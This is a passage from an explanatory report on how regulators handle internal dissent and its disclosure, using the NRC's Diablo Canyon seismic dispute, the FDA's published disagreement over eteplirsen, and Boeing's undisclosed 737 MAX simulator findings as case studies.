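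Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe support can take 100 units of stress. The licence's method gives 80 units at 0.40 g, so the support passes. The easier Hosgri method gives 70 units at 0.75 g, so it passes again. The Shoreline fault's 0.62 g is less than 0.75 g, so the staff's comparison would show no problem. But if stress rises in proportion to shaking, the licence's method gives 124 units at 0.62 g, and the support fails.

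Peck had no such calculation for the plant's actual equipment, but he argued that the rules required PG&E to produce one and that it had not. A plant may run only while its essential equipment is "operable", meaning that it can reasonably be expected to do its job under the conditions in the licence. If the owner cannot show this, it must take the steps its licence prescribes, which can include shutting down. Peck therefore recommended that the reactors shut down until PG&E had shown that the equipment could take the higher stresses, or the NRC had formally approved an exception. He also complained that the staff's answer covered only the Shoreline fault, not the other two, and warned that other plant owners could use it as a precedent.

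Peck's claim was narrower than some headlines suggested. According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains*, he argued that running outside the design limits wears away safety margins, and "no immediate or significant safety issues were noted".

Some of Peck's colleagues thought the new earthquake science fell outside the ordinary inspection rules. They preferred the approach the agency had proposed for plants in the central and eastern United States, in which owners would compare new estimates of earthquake probability with their licences and the agency would then decide based on the risk. Peck replied that PG&E had also calculated the strongest shaking from each fault, the same kind of figure as in the licence, so the agency could compare the two directly.

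By Peck's account, PG&E's vice president for engineering defended the company in October 2010 by telling the inspectors that it had once agreed with the NRC to judge new earthquake findings only against the 1988 study, and that the agreement had been left out of the official record by mistake. Peck also reports that PG&E staff indicated that December that the Shoreline figures were too high for the equipment to pass by the licence's own methods. That would be the most damaging evidence in the case, but it comes from one side of the dispute. PG&E quoted the NRC's letter of April 2009 when it explained in writing why it would not make the assessment. Peck believed that the letter was wrong because PG&E had given the agency incomplete and inaccurate information, so in his view the company was relying on an error it had caused.

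The staff's comparison is decent evidence that the plant was in no immediate danger, but much weaker evidence that it met its licence, which Peck was there to check. He pointed out that the NRC could have amended the licence or granted an exemption. PG&E had applied for an amendment, but the agency had not accepted the application for review.

### How the opinion became public

The inspectors raised Peck's finding with PG&E in September 2010 and briefed the head of the NRC's regional office on it in October. That month, they also asked to list it as an unresolved item in an inspection report, but the regional office refused. According to *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (Peck, 2014), Peck began using the two formal procedures in 2012.

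Peck filed the differing professional opinion on 19 July 2013, and the review panel ruled against him, according to New Times, a local newspaper. The decision left the staff's comparison in place. Peck appealed to Mark Satorius, the Executive Director, who as a regional administrator had rejected an earlier opinion and defended his decision when the objector appealed.

New Times wrote about the dispute in June 2013, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, described Peck's findings in a report that November, according to its *Diablo Canyon*. But the opinion itself stayed inside the agency until 25 August 2014, when the Associated Press reported on it, a day after an earthquake near Napa had put California's faults in the news. Until then, the NRC's published statements had presented the plant as safe without disclosing that the agency's former senior inspector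 there wanted it shut down.

Friends of the Earth, a group that opposed the plant, said in *Diablo Canyon secret document details federal safety alarm* (2014) that Peck had asked the agency to make his opinion public and it had not done so. This is a fair complaint about the rule but a weaker one about how the agency treated Peck, because the agency normally waited for a case to close before asking any objector about publication.

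Internal NRC emails, which the agency later released, show that on 26 August, the day after the story, Renée Pedersen, who managed both procedures, asked colleagues to start checking the file for release before the appeal was over. One email she forwarded mentioned that Senator Barbara Boxer planned a hearing. By 8 September, the reviewers had found nothing to redact. At 1:46 p.m. on 9 September, Pedersen sent Peck Satorius's decision rejecting his appeal and offered him full publication, publication without his name, or no publication. He chose publication, and the file was online by 11:04 the next morning. A second announcement about the plant's earthquake safety followed within an hour of the release, and New Times' *Solid Ground* described the two together as reports claiming that the plant was safe.

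The case had taken almost 14 months. Since the reviewers found nothing to redact, the secrecy seems to have come from the rule about open cases, not from anything sensitive in the opinion. The rule is defensible, because a panel can weigh a technical question more calmly without a public campaign. But the agency could have protected the panel and still told the public that an opinion was pending.

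The release also did not settle what the licence required. A later paper in the NRC's files cites Peck's case and disputes other accounts of the plant's licensing basis.

### Cases, outcomes and fear of reprisal

Formal dissent at the NRC is rare. The agency has thousands of staff, but its chart of non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 has a scale that stops at 25 a year. The NRC numbers differing professional opinions by year, and Peck's, filed in July 2013, was the second that year. The internal list in the released emails includes at least eight differing professional opinions for 2005.

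The share of objectors who win is much harder to establish, partly because of how the agency keeps its records. When an objector and a manager settle quickly, the objector withdraws the case. When someone refuses to approve a draft but signs once it has been changed to their satisfaction, the final document doesn't mention the objection, although the agency keeps the form. A count of upheld opinions would leave out both outcomes, which may be the best results the procedures produce.

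A rejected appeal can still lead to changes. Three employees who challenged the agency's policy on licensing new nuclear fuel plants appealed in November 2006. The Executive Director at the time did not answer until January 2008, a wait about as long as Peck's whole case. He supported the earlier decision against them but also called for changes to the agency's licensing guidance. One of the three, Melanie Galloway, was among the officials copied on the emails about Peck's appeal in 2014, so dissent had evidently not ended her career there. Peck was also still at the agency then, as a senior instructor, but two cases are little evidence of how safe other staff felt.

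Staff surveys would be better evidence. The NRC drew on its Inspector General's safety culture surveys and the government-wide Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey when it revised its two directives, but the directives do not report how many staff feared reprisal.

The NRC has repeatedly changed its dissent procedures after its own reviewers found problems. When it issued a new directive on differing professional opinions in 2004, it explained that the rewrite followed an Inspector General's audit and a special panel's review. The Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* later recommended that management define its expectations for non-concurrence and communicate them clearly to staff. Another NRC review collected users' complaints about both procedures and recommended ways to address the most common ones. The agency also cites a June 2018 study of reprisals and their chilling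 effect among its reasons for the latest versions of both directives. Those versions forbid retaliation and list seven places to report it, starting with the employee's immediate supervisor.

### Since the reform order of May 2025

In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on reforming the NRC. It is unclear whether the order has changed either procedure. Both were still a concern that June, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that promotes advanced reactors, held a private workshop for former commissioners, senior leaders and staff. One of the workshop's four sessions was on improving differing professional opinions and the concurrence process, according to the Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), published in October.

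A separate executive order, on labour relations, may have weakened protection for staff who use the dissent procedures. In August 2025, the NRC (2025) cited that order when it removed references to its union agreement from the directive that governs all its other directives. If the agreement no longer applies, unionised staff have lost the union grievance procedure, one of the seven routes for complaints about retaliation. Faster licensing would put particular pressure on non-concurrence, because the due date of the disputed document determines how long anyone has to answer the objection.

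## The Food and Drug Administration: a legal duty to publish reviewers' disagreements

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its doctors, statisticians and chemists review the evidence for a new drug and recommend approval or refusal, but a senior official sometimes overrules them. If the official approves a new drug against their advice, federal law requires the agency to publish the disagreement soon after. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, lets the official who decided a dissenter's case choose how much of the file to release.

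### What the agency must publish

Congress added the duty in 2007. The text, in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, requires the FDA to post an "action package" on its website within 30 days of approving a drug or biological product whose active ingredient it has not approved before. The package includes the documents FDA staff wrote during the review. For any other drug, such as a new form of an old medicine, the 30 days start only when the agency receives a third freedom-of-information request for the package.

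The package includes a summary review, which the FDA must post within 48 hours of approval unless it needs redacting. It gives the conclusions of every reviewing discipline and notes "disagreements with the applicant and within the review team and how they were resolved". It must also explain any "nonconcurrence", where someone declined to endorse a conclusion. A division or office director who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review.

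Once a scientific review is final, neither the reviewer nor management may change it. A manager can argue with the reviewer before then, but cannot tone down the finished review for publication. The FDA may withhold trade secrets, confidential commercial or financial information, and anything else exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, including some internal memoranda.

### How staff appeal a scientific decision

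Reviewers can contest a decision through an internal procedure, though the law on publication gives them no way to do so. FDA (2009), a staff guide amended in 2021, requires each of the agency's centres, such as those for drugs and biological products, to have its own written procedure for scientific disputes. In the drug centre, an objector writes to the manager one level above whoever made the disputed decision. That manager answers in writing, and the objector can continue up to the centre director. If the consequences could be serious enough, the director can appoint a panel, typically with one member from the objector's list and, if possible, one from outside the agency. The panel advises the director, who makes the decision. FDA instructions for the biologics centre give its director 30 calendar days to settle a dispute that reaches that level.

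An objector who loses has ten days to appeal to the agency's leadership. The appeal must explain the disagreement, its history, the possible harm to public health and the remedy the objector wants. A board of ombudsmen and other officials, chaired by the FDA's chief scientist, should finish its review by day 60. Members from the centre in dispute do not take part. The Commissioner, who heads the agency, gives a written decision with a short rationale by day 90.

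The board reviews whether the centre followed its procedures, considered all the relevant evidence and gave the objector a chance to be heard. It does not rule on who is right about the science. If the centre fell short, the Commissioner can send the dispute back to the same centre director. Work on the application continues during the appeal, and the agency may make its final decision in that time, unless the director finds that the appeal raises a significant risk to public health and that waiting would do no harm. The guide makes everyone involved responsible for protecting objectors from retaliation.

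### Eteplirsen: a rise of three parts in a thousand

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one in 3,600 boys. A faulty gene leaves their muscles with almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. The boys gradually lose the ability to walk, and die of heart or lung failure between their teens and their thirties. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to make muscle cells skip part of the faulty genetic instructions and produce a shortened dystrophin that partly works, similar to the protein found in people with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease. The drug suits about 13% of boys with Duchenne, who in 2016 had no approved treatment for the disease itself.

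Sarepta wanted *accelerated approval*, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients. The company must show that the drug affects a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory measure that stands in for the benefit, and that this effect is "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit. It must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. FDA staff agreed that dystrophin was a suitable surrogate and that eteplirsen raised it, but they disagreed about whether the rise was big enough to be reasonably likely to help patients.

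The published file contains the main arguments on both sides, including the memo by the acting chief scientist, Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, and the 27-page appeal by Ellis Unger, who directed the office responsible for the drug. Sarepta's first study had 12 boys. For 24 weeks, four took a lower dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo. All 12 then took the drug for years. A second study, still under way, supplied muscle samples from 13 boys, of which 12 gave usable results.

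| Measurement | Boys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of muscle fibres with any dystrophin, first study, week 180 | 11 | 17.4%, against 1.1% in comparison samples |
| Amount of dystrophin, first study, week 180 | 11 | 0.93% of the normal level |
| Rise in the amount of dystrophin over 48 weeks, second study | 12 | 0.22–0.32% of the normal level |

The first row looks far more impressive than the others because that method counts a fibre as positive no matter how little dystrophin it contains. Most of the comparison samples also came from boys outside the study. The third row is the most reliable, since researchers compared each boy's muscle before and after treatment, and FDA staff watched the laboratory work. The range reflects different ways of handling readings too low to measure. Dystrophin rose by 0.25% of the normal level or less in eight of the 12 boys, and by more than 1% in only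 one.

Unger gave three reasons in his appeal for thinking this was too little. Laboratories measured dystrophin so differently that nobody could compare Sarepta's figures with published cases of mild disease, and Sarepta's own interim chief executive had warned against trying. Even if one made the comparison, experts had proposed about 10% of the normal level as the minimum for a measurable benefit. Dystrophin is also a structural protein, so a trace of it cannot have the effect of a trace of an enzyme, which can act repeatedly. Unger compared the gain to clearing a thirty-second of an inch from a pavement under ten inches of snow.

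His third reason was that the boys had not done better. The first study showed no effect on how far they could walk in six minutes at 24 or 48 weeks. After about three and a half years on the drug, their decline looked the same as that of untreated boys. Of the five who had best kept their walking ability, two had the highest dystrophin levels in the study and three had almost none.

Janet Woodcock, who directed the drug centre, drew the opposite conclusion. She pointed out that nobody had established a minimum useful level of dystrophin, because no earlier drug had raised it. She thought the published research, though flawed, suggested that differences below 10% could matter. Even six more months of walking would be valuable to a boy, though that would not change his diagnosis from severe to mild disease. She also found a link between dystrophin and a different movement score, but Unger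 considered the correlation poor, as one might expect with so few patients.

At a public meeting of outside advisers in April 2016, Woodcock said that the FDA worried a great deal about approving a useless drug and too little about refusing one that worked. In her decision, she justified the "greatest flexibility possible" by citing the fatal course of the disease, the small number of patients, their age and the lack of any alternative. The drug had also seemed fairly safe, although Unger replied that only a few dozen patients had taken it and that long-term infusion lines would cause infections.

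Woodcock's point about the unknown minimum is a good answer to the claim that eteplirsen could not work, but Unger accepted that some boys might benefit. The law required a reasonable likelihood of benefit, and he argued that Woodcock had to show it. He had the stronger case on that question, because neither the laboratory figures nor the boys' decline showed such a likelihood. Borio reviewed the same evidence and also thought it inadequate. She and the reviewers wanted Sarepta to test much higher doses, which had made the drug work far better in animals.

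### The appeal

Woodcock had leaned towards approval since 2014. On 4 May 2016, after the advisers had voted 7–6 against accelerated approval, she told the review team that she intended to approve eteplirsen, though she had not yet seen their draft reviews. Unger and his colleagues persuaded her to wait for the second study's samples. On 3 June she wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days if the samples showed "a meaningful increase in dystrophin". This condition nearly settled in advance which result would decide the matter, but nobody had defined "meaningful". When the samples showed a rise of about 0.3%, Woodcock considered it disappointing but sufficient, and Unger considered it insufficient.

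Woodcock signed her decision on 14 July. Unger finished his review two days later and appealed on 18 July. He and Woodcock had agreed to skip the expert panel. He thought a panel would be pointless because she had made up her mind, and it could have added another 50 business days. The drug centre's rules also did not provide for a dispute in which its director was a party.

The board concluded that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence and that Unger had had ample opportunity to argue with her, as he conceded. It was still troubled by how she had run the review. Staff normally write their reviews first and pass them up for agreement or disagreement, but Woodcock, the most senior person involved, had announced the outcome before they finished. When she circulated her reasoning, most of the team no longer saw any point in challenging it. At least two team members had left the FDA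 or were leaving, and one reviewer would speak to the board only anonymously. Under the FDA's guidance on its "Equal Voice" process, all staff should share an understanding of who will make a decision, although the decision-maker may change along the way.

Borio also pointed out in the memo that, even in the appeal, nobody had reviewed Unger's scientific arguments under a formal procedure. If anyone had weighed them, it was Woodcock, who had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". The board recommended against sending the case back to her and urged the Commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or convene experts to do it.

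On 16 September, Califf deferred to Woodcock. He found no basis for the view that patients or other outsiders had unduly influenced her, according to the Lincoln Daily News, but he warned that the "serious shortcomings" in eteplirsen's development should not set a broad precedent. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that he considered the evidence adequate to support her conclusion and did not claim more technical expertise than the people already involved. He later said he did not think a political appointee should be "delving into individual product decisions", according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). Such deference is a sensible protection against political interference, but it means that when a centre director overrules her own scientists, nobody above her will judge the science.

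### What the file told the public

The FDA approved eteplirsen (Exondys 51) on 19 September 2016. Fortune (2016) quotes Woodcock as saying that the approval "makes this drug available to patients based on initial data" and that Sarepta had to run a confirmatory trial. Her statement was candid about the uncertainty, but a parent or doctor needed more information to judge how small the measured effect was. They could learn from the published file that the review team had unanimously recommended refusal, what its reasons were, and that it thought the approved dose was too low.

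Readers could also learn about considerations unrelated to dystrophin, which an official announcement would rarely include. Woodcock told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without approval it would lack the money to continue studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. She had a public-health argument for this, since patients might otherwise lose a whole line of research. Unger, who had received 2,792 e-mails urging approval, feared that approval would signal that political pressure guided the agency.

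The file was also incomplete. In Unger's discussion of possible toxicity, the FDA blacked out most of a sentence about a closely related drug, marking it as confidential commercial information, so readers cannot tell what his safety point was. Some of the correspondence came out only in a later release. CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency* describes an e-mail in which Unger warned Califf that the agency could now approve a drug for a rare disease solely on the centre director's opinion.

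Borio's memo also accused Sarepta of "serious irresponsibility" for its part in publishing and promoting selective data. A 2013 paper in *Annals of Neurology* had reported a striking rise in dystrophin, but the rise was smaller when three pathologists re-read the images without knowing which boys had taken the drug. Califf called for a retraction. According to BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*, the journal's editor invited him to send evidence of an error, which the paper's authors could then answer. The editor dismissed the FDA report as the product of "internal political squabbling", but its publication had let outsiders see the evidence behind the accusation.

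Unger remained frank despite the prospect of publication. He called eteplirsen "a scientifically elegant placebo" and kept his job. Citeline's *FDA's Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent* reports that he was still criticising the approval at a later public panel. But a senior official's behaviour is weak evidence of how junior reviewers feel, and the anonymous witness suggests that some were more cautious.

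### The confirmatory trial and a second Sarepta drug

Accelerated approval depends on the later trial, because that trial should show who was right, the reviewers or the official who overruled them. Unger doubted that the trial would make much difference. He wrote in 2016 that the FDA had never managed to take a drug off the market because its benefit went unconfirmed after accelerated approval.

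Eteplirsen's trial was late when the FDA considered golodirsen, another Sarepta drug for Duchenne, according to Citeline's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. Sarepta again relied on dystrophin as the surrogate, and Unger objected to approving a second drug on that unproven measure. He also raised concerns about infections and kidney damage. The FDA first refused the application. Sarepta appealed, and Peter Stein, who headed the Office of New Drugs, granted the appeal but criticised the company for the delay to eteplirsen's trial. The drug went on sale as Vyondys 53.

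Califf had not wanted eteplirsen to set a broad precedent, but within a few years its maker won approval for a similar drug with the same kind of evidence, over the same reviewer's objection. Publishing the first dispute did not prevent the second, but it let outsiders compare the two decisions and see that the agency had approved the second drug before it had the promised evidence on the first.

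### Where the duty stops

The duty takes effect only once the FDA has approved a drug, so nobody can use the summary review to influence the decision. The public knew of the reviewers' doubts about eteplirsen earlier because of the advisers' meeting in April. There, Ronald Farkas, who led the clinical review, said the drug did not appear to "unequivocally" produce dystrophin (RAPS, 2016). But the law allows the FDA to skip such a meeting for a new drug if it summarises its reasons in its letter to the company.

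The law that requires a summary review when the FDA approves an application does not require one when it refuses. The FDA instead sends the company a *complete response letter*, as eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* explains. Under a separate provision, anyone can ask for the company's safety and effectiveness data, but generally only after the company has abandoned the application or exhausted its legal appeals. In July 2025, the FDA began publishing batches of refusal letters on its own initiative. These letters give the company the agency's reasons, but they are not a record of who inside the agency disagreed.

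This leaves an imbalance that Woodcock might have recognised. A reviewer who thinks the FDA is approving a useless drug can expect the public to read the objection within weeks, but a reviewer who thinks it is wrongly refusing a good drug cannot, although patients may suffer just as much from that mistake.

Warnings about drugs already on sale follow another procedure. If the FDA learns of a new risk that belongs on the label, it notifies the company, which has 30 days to propose a change or explain why it sees no need for one. The two may then negotiate for up to 30 days, or longer if the FDA agrees, before the FDA can order the change. The agency must also post quarterly reports of new safety signals from its database of side effects. None of these rules requires it to publish a disagreement among its staff about whether a warning is necessary. A reviewer who wanted a stronger warning and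 was overruled would have to rely on the internal appeal.

In August 2025 the agency added to its internal rules with a staff guide, "Gold Standard Science at FDA", which includes a section on reporting concerns about how the agency applies those standards (FDA, 2025). The FDA can change this guide on its own, but it would need Congress to repeal the duty to publish.

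## Boeing 737 MAX: test findings that the regulator and the public did not get

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both planes were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and all 346 people aboard the two flights died. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly forced the nose down. Boeing engineers had asked about this danger years earlier, and in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had reacted too slowly to a similar fault in a simulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies that American airliners are safe to fly, did not receive the simulator result.

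Much of the evidence comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's language is severe, but it relies largely on Boeing's own emails and test documents.

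### MCAS and the four-second assumption

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When the nose pointed too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Gates, Miletich and colleagues explained in the Seattle Times that Boeing first designed MCAS for extreme, high-speed conditions, so that the MAX would feel like an older 737. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further.

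The aircraft had two vanes on the fuselage that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that vane wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots cut power to the stabiliser with two switches. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

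Boeing relied on pilots to counter a false activation, which it assumed would look to them like a "runaway stabiliser", a familiar fault in which the stabiliser's motor runs by itself. The FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise and counter that fault within four seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing's conclusion that pilots could react in this time helped put the failure in the "major" category, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating did not require a back-up such as a second sensor.

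Little evidence supported the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. An international team of regulators reviewing the certification found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms that a failed vane could set off at once. The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before it crashed. That crew landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told them to use the switches.

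### The simulator session

On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which the stabiliser had run away during a steadily tightening turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach for the cut-out switch and judged the failure "catastrophic". The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

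The engineer asked the pilots whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make crews quick enough to justify rating the failure "hazardous", or whether it should be rated catastrophic on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". This was the right question, and a catastrophic rating would have required a safer design.

Between 2015 and June 2018, Boeing recorded the result in at least six versions of its "coordination sheet", an internal document on MCAS's requirements. In nearly the same words each time, Boeing described the failure as hazardous if trained pilots worked together and reacted in a typical time of about four seconds, and catastrophic if they took more than ten seconds to react. The last version appeared more than a year after the FAA had certified the aircraft.

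The finding was well documented, but it did not reach the people who most needed it. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign of MCAS but told the House Transportation Committee that he learned of the ten-second result only while preparing for his 2020 interview. He said he also had not known that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, did not know of the result either. Boeing could find no record of sending any of the sheets to the FAA, and said the rules had not required it to. The committee found no evidence that airlines or their pilots received the result.

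The simulator had shown that a trained pilot might try to intervene and still be too late. Teal played down the importance of this result, saying he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. His response did not address pilots who intervened too late. A session with two pilots cannot establish how often airline crews would be too slow. But Boeing's case for relying on the pilots depended on slow reactions being very rare, and one of its own test pilots had just reacted slowly, without the full set of alarms that a real sensor failure could produce.

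On 30 March 2016, hours after Leverkuhn and Teal had approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. It is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing later argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because the procedure for a runaway stabiliser was the same whatever the cause. The procedure was the same, but pilots first had to recognise that it applied, and leaving MCAS out of the manual made that harder.

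### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees are called *authorised representatives*, and they check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet its rules. According to Gates and colleagues, Boeing engineers with this authority developed the safety analysis for MCAS, in which they concluded that the system met all the FAA's rules. Foreign regulators received the analysis too.

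The arrangement is useful because a company's engineers know a new design better than any outsider. But a representative who reports a contrary finding to the FAA may delay the employer's aircraft, which the representative's boss may be under pressure to deliver. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

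Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid a simulator training requirement for the MAX. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required such training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided what training to require, Boeing announced in a press release that these pilots would not need a simulator course.

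MCAS threatened that promise. According to the minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting, calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Staff decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. The House Transportation Committee has no evidence that the representative told the FAA the reason for this wording.

Another representative came close to predicting the accidents. In December 2015, this engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS was countering his efforts to trim the aircraft, the same engineer recommended investigating the problem. When an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked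 whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

A meeting on 22 June settled the matter. Its minutes describe the trim problem as an "easy fix" and conclude that MCAS did not need to be redesigned to deal with a sensor failure. Boeing later said that its technical experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage the condition with well-understood techniques. The engineers' questions were discussed and answered in writing, but the answer relied on the same untested assumption about how pilots would react, and the representative did not take the concern to the FAA.

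At least four authorised representatives also prepared, approved or received the coordination sheets with the ten-second result. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. Not telling the FAA about such results did not always break a rule, so representatives could follow the delegation system's rules and still leave the regulator uninformed.

Boeing also knowingly gave customers false information about a MAX alert that was supposed to warn pilots when the two vanes disagreed. The alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and blamed its software supplier, though it had tested the software itself in 2015 and missed the fault. An authorised representative accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020. A year after the discovery, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as though it worked. The FAA had not considered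 the alert necessary for safety, but Boeing had to deliver it in working order because it was part of the approved design.

FAA managers also overruled the agency's own experts about lightning protection on the Boeing 787. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues didn't report them.

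### Ewbank's complaint

Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint after the second crash. The New York Times and the Seattle Times reported on it in October 2019. He said Boeing had rejected safety improvements, including *synthetic airspeed*, because of their cost. This system, which Boeing already used on the 787, calculates the aircraft's speed from other data so that a computer can check the ordinary instruments against it. Ewbank argued that it could also have detected a bad angle-of-attack reading and kept other systems from relying on that reading.

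Internal emails from February 2013 support part of his account. They show an engineer suggesting synthetic airspeed for the MAX. Managers rejected it because of the cost, and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training, which the programme aimed to avoid. Synthetic airspeed might not have prevented the crashes, since that would have depended on how Boeing connected it to MCAS.

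Boeing replied publicly that it gave employees several ways to raise concerns, considered complaints thoroughly and protected complainants' confidentiality. The reply did not address the complaint's technical argument. The complaint also came too late to affect certification, unlike the questions engineers raised in 2015 and 2016.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, warned Boeing before either crash. In June 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, that schedule pressure was harming quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would have halted production over such problems, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production. Pierson's warning concerned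 factory work, not the design of MCAS, but it reached a manager with the power to act on it.

### The projection of 15 more crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to remind pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. It did not ground the MAX, and it expected Boeing to change the software. FAA staff then used a standard method to estimate the risk if the aircraft kept flying with the directive in force but without a repair. They finished on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal.

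The FAA's staff estimated the risk by multiplying how often a fault would occur by the chance that it would cause a crash. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly to a false activation. For an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, they projected more than 15 further fatal crashes, or about one every two years, with over 2,900 deaths.

The short-term risk looked much smaller, which helps to explain why the FAA let the aircraft fly while it waited for a repair. A rough calculation spreads the 15 projected crashes evenly over the fleet, which gives one for every 9,600 years of aircraft service. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019. Roughly 350 aircraft flying for seven months would add up to about 200 years of service, so the chance of a crash in that time would be around 2%.

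The calculation depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If one in ten pilots failed instead of one in 100, the calculated interim risk would be about 20%. By then, two Lion Air crews had faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. In Boeing's simulator, one of two test pilots had been too slow. These are tiny samples, and the directive should have better prepared later crews, but the results did not support a 99% success rate. The ten-second result would have been relevant to the FAA's estimate, but there is no evidence that its analysts had it.

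The analysis went to a review board in the FAA's Seattle office on 11 December. It is still unclear how far up it went from there, because the agency refused to tell the House Transportation Committee which senior officials had known of it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said in December 2019 that he was not familiar with its details. The analysts had not formally objected to keeping the MAX in service, but their work contradicted the impression that the directive had dealt with the danger.

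Neither the FAA nor Boeing made the projection public, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. They also gave airlines and pilots incomplete information. The FAA deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft of its directive, and Boeing's bulletin to crews did not name the system either. Boeing described MCAS to its customers only on 10 November, after airlines had asked about it.

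On 27 November, a Boeing official told representatives of American Airlines' pilots that MCAS was "just a little bit of software in the flight control system". The Boeing officials at the meeting expected a repair in about six weeks and promised to do everything they could to prevent another crash. One of the pilots' representatives objected that the Lion Air crew hadn't even known the system was on the aircraft.

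In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had not redone its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful in 2016, but maintained that it had broken no rule. In January 2019, it wrote to the agency that adding MCAS did not affect flight safety, and proposed training in which pilots would only have to read about the system. A draft FAA review dated 8 February also found no breach of the rules. Six days later, Bahrami and his colleagues briefed two leading members of the House committee. They focused on the Lion Air pilots' mistakes and described the crash as a "one-off".

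The FAA kept to its position even after the second crash. On 12 March, Dan Elwell, its acting head, said the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the aircraft. Several other countries had already grounded it. The FAA grounded it the next day, after satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes.

Stephen Dickson, who later took over the FAA, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made its decision. He then confirmed in writing that the agency had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that it had already decided to require a design change. Although the final accident report was still months away, the agency knew enough to order a repair and estimate how many deaths to expect without one, and therefore enough to tell the airlines about that estimate.

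### The 2020 Act, the expert panel and the criminal case

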